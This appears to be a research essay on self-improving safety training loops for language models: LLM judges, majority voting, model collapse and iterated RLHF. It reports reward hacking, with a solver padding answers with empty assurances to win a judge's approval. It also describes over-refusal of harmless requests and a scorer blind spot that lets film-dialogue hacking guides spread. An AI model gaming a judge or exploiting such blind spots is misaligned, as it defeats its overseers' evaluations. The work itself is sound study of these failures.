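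A stock refusal is an obvious candidate for a shared direction in safety training. It fits every harmful request, so every harmful prompt pushes the model towards it, and only harmless prompts push the model away. Ding's theory doesn't cover this case, but it suggests that adding more harmful prompts without more harmless ones could make a model refuse too much. STAIR and several other methods did increase refusals of harmless requests.

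Wrong majority votes are not always harmful, because errors that differ from prompt to prompt can cancel in the average update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority votes can replace verified answers, and looks for errors that share a direction across a batch, since those add up.

### A judge that learns to say yes

Majority voting is an unusually crude scorer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a scorer closer to the judges in safety loops. A language model acting as judge reads a maths problem, a solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model both solved the problems and judged the solutions.

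At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers, and accuracy on grade-school maths rose from roughly 30% to above 90%. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions contained more and more empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times.

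Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found patterns that most of the judges approved. Showing the judge the correct answers to some training problems helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it saw 1%.

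One problem in a hundred is enough, perhaps partly because the reward is a logarithm. Suppose empty assurances raise the judge's confidence in a wrong solution from 90% to 99%, which increases the reward by 0.095. On a problem where the judge is given the true answer, its confidence might fall to 0.01%, for a reward of −9.2. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is about 0.092, which nearly cancels the gain. A pass/fail reward has no such steep penalty, so a safety loop with a pass/fail classifier might need more trusted examples.

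For safety, the equivalent would be a small set of requests with reliable human verdicts, mixed into every round. Reliable verdicts are harder to get than answers to maths problems. The set would also need to include the kinds of request the scorer fails on, since a correct verdict on a plain wifi request gives no information about film scenes.

### Retraining on filtered text, and what fresh data can do

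Variety can disappear even without a faulty scorer. If each model trains on samples of the previous model's output, rare answers eventually fail to appear in a sample and are lost permanently. Researchers usually reserve the term *model collapse* for this, and Ding treats it as related to but distinct from majority-vote collapse.

A model's answers can lose variety quickly over repeated rounds. Suppose that in each round the developer stores eight random answers to a prompt, and the trained model reproduces exactly those answers in the same proportions. Two drafts from the new model have a one-in-eight chance of copying the same stored answer, so the probability that two drafts differ falls by an eighth per round on average, to 51% of its original value after five rounds and 7% after twenty.

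Fresh answers from the original source, such as people or the original model, stop this decline. If each stored answer has a 1% chance of being fresh, variety settles at 12% of its starting level. With a 10% chance it settles at 57%, and with a 50% chance at 84%. A real network should lose variety more slowly than this because it learns from many prompts at once and doesn't memorize eight answers.

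Filtering is meant to remove variety, and in the limit that Yang and colleagues described, only the top-scoring answers remain. Some loss of variety is acceptable for the sake of safety if the scorer is right, but if it ranks bad answers at the very top, the loop removes the good ones.

### How a blind spot takes over

In the earlier example, 19% of the model's drafts are ordinary hacking guides, which the scorer ranks last, and 1% are film dialogue, which it ranks first. If the developer repeatedly runs best-of-4 and distils the result perfectly, M rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-4^M search, so the share of film dialogue after M rounds is 1 − 0.99^(4^M).

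| Perfect rounds of best-of-4 | Film dialogue | All unsafe answers | Chance of a safe answer among eight drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 47% | 47% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 47% |
| 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% | 0.03% |

The first round cuts the rate of unsafe answers by four fifths. But the model is worse after the second round than after the first, and after the third it is less safe than it was before training.

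The last column shows when the error becomes entrenched. A developer who corrects the scorer after three rounds can still recover with an ordinary search, because eight drafts nearly always include a safe one. After five rounds, the same search with a corrected scorer would find a safe draft on only about one request in 3,700. More training doesn't easily help either, because the search almost never produces a good answer to copy in imitation or a better draft to pair with a worse one in DPO.

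The calculation assumes that each round copies the search perfectly, that the scorer never changes and that film dialogue always outscores everything else. The third assumption matters most because extra rounds, like extra drafts in a single search, remove the effects of moderate scoring errors and entrench only the errors that give an output the highest score.

Real training copies searches imperfectly, so a blind spot would usually take over more slowly. STAIR's models used their own ratings for three rounds and kept improving by GPT-4o's assessment, so no blind spot that GPT-4o could detect took over in that time. The experiment can't rule out a blind spot that GPT-4o shares.

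Fresh data is a weak defence against this kind of error. Under best-of-4, a rare answer that always wins becomes almost four times as common in every round. To stop it from growing, clean answers from outside would have to make up at least three quarters of the training data. With only a tenth, film dialogue still reaches about 75% after four rounds and levels off near 90%. However, that tenth would keep at least one safe answer among eight drafts 57% of the time, however long the loop ran, so a developer who later discovered the blind spot would still have safe answers to select.

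### Retraining the scorer

A blind spot also becomes easier to find as it spreads. If people compare two drafts for each of 1,000 requests, they will see about 20 pieces of film dialogue before training and about 300 after two rounds. Anyone who recognizes the dialogue as a hacking guide can correct the scorer. This is the idea behind *iterated* reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the developer collects new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model and optimizes the policy again.

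In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this works. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a much smaller reward model on its choices. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller reward model and used the larger one to grade the result.

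Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it was still positive at that distance, and the small reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

Three design choices made the difference between steady improvement and failure, or turned out to matter less than one might expect:

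| Design choice | What worked best | How the alternatives did |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Pool the data from every round | Using only the latest data, or a fixed-size sample, helped less |
| Reward model | Use the latest one | Averaging scores or weights from all rounds did about as well |
| Starting point for the policy | Return to the original model each round | Continuing from the latest policy did much worse |

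When each round started from the latest policy, training failed in a way that resembles entrenchment. The policy overoptimized early and never recovered, even though the reward model was learning from new preferences. The policy's answers had become less varied, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights allowed steady improvement in most runs, but the most badly overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

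Returning to the original model, as STAR-S does, makes sense given the film example. It restores the mix in which 80% of drafts are safe, so there are many safe drafts for the corrected reward model to select. But each round also discards what the policy has learned and must relearn it from the data. A larger reward model narrowed the gap between the methods, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that the blended starting point might eventually catch up.

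These results are encouraging, but as in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiment, the model that supplied the preferences also did the grading, so the grading could not reveal errors that this model misses. Retraining the scorer corrects the errors that its raters can recognize. When the model supplies its own new preferences, the loop has no such outside correction, unless the model judges better than it writes.

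### When further rounds stop helping

A model can improve by selecting among its own answers only if it can tell good ones from bad. The *generation-verification gap* measures this as the average quality of the answers the model approves minus the average quality of all its answers. When the gap reaches zero, another round of self-training adds nothing.

The gap can close for good or bad reasons. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe, and when the model judges them, it approves every safe answer and 30% of the unsafe ones. The developer trains the model on the approved answers, the model learns to reproduce them perfectly, and the process repeats. The result depends on whether the model approves unsafe answers at random or always approves the same kind.

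| Invented example: safe answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong approvals | 50% | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| The same kind always approved | 50% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The gap shrinks when errors are random because few unsafe answers remain, but when errors are consistent it closes after one round because the model accepts every unsafe answer that remains. The two cases look identical after the first round, so one successful round doesn't show that more rounds will help. This example is milder than the film dialogue, which kept spreading because it outscored good answers.

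Rentschler and Roberts report evidence that judging answers can be easier than producing them. Changing the judge affected accuracy less than changing the model solving the problems. They also found little difference between a judge that trained along with the solver and a frozen copy of the original model. The solver's accuracy rose from 30% to over 90% while its judging apparently improved little, so the advantage of judging over solving must have narrowed. Meta's self-rewarding models also improved much more at writing responses than at judging them.

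He and colleagues found that self-verification produced sustained improvement in tasks where checking is easier than solving, without the collapse they saw with majority votes and confidence. They call this evidence preliminary. Checking whether numbers add up to a target takes one line of arithmetic, but recognizing that a film scene contains working instructions may take as much understanding as deciding not to write it. If so, the gap between checking and solving is small from the start, and the loop needs outside judgements.
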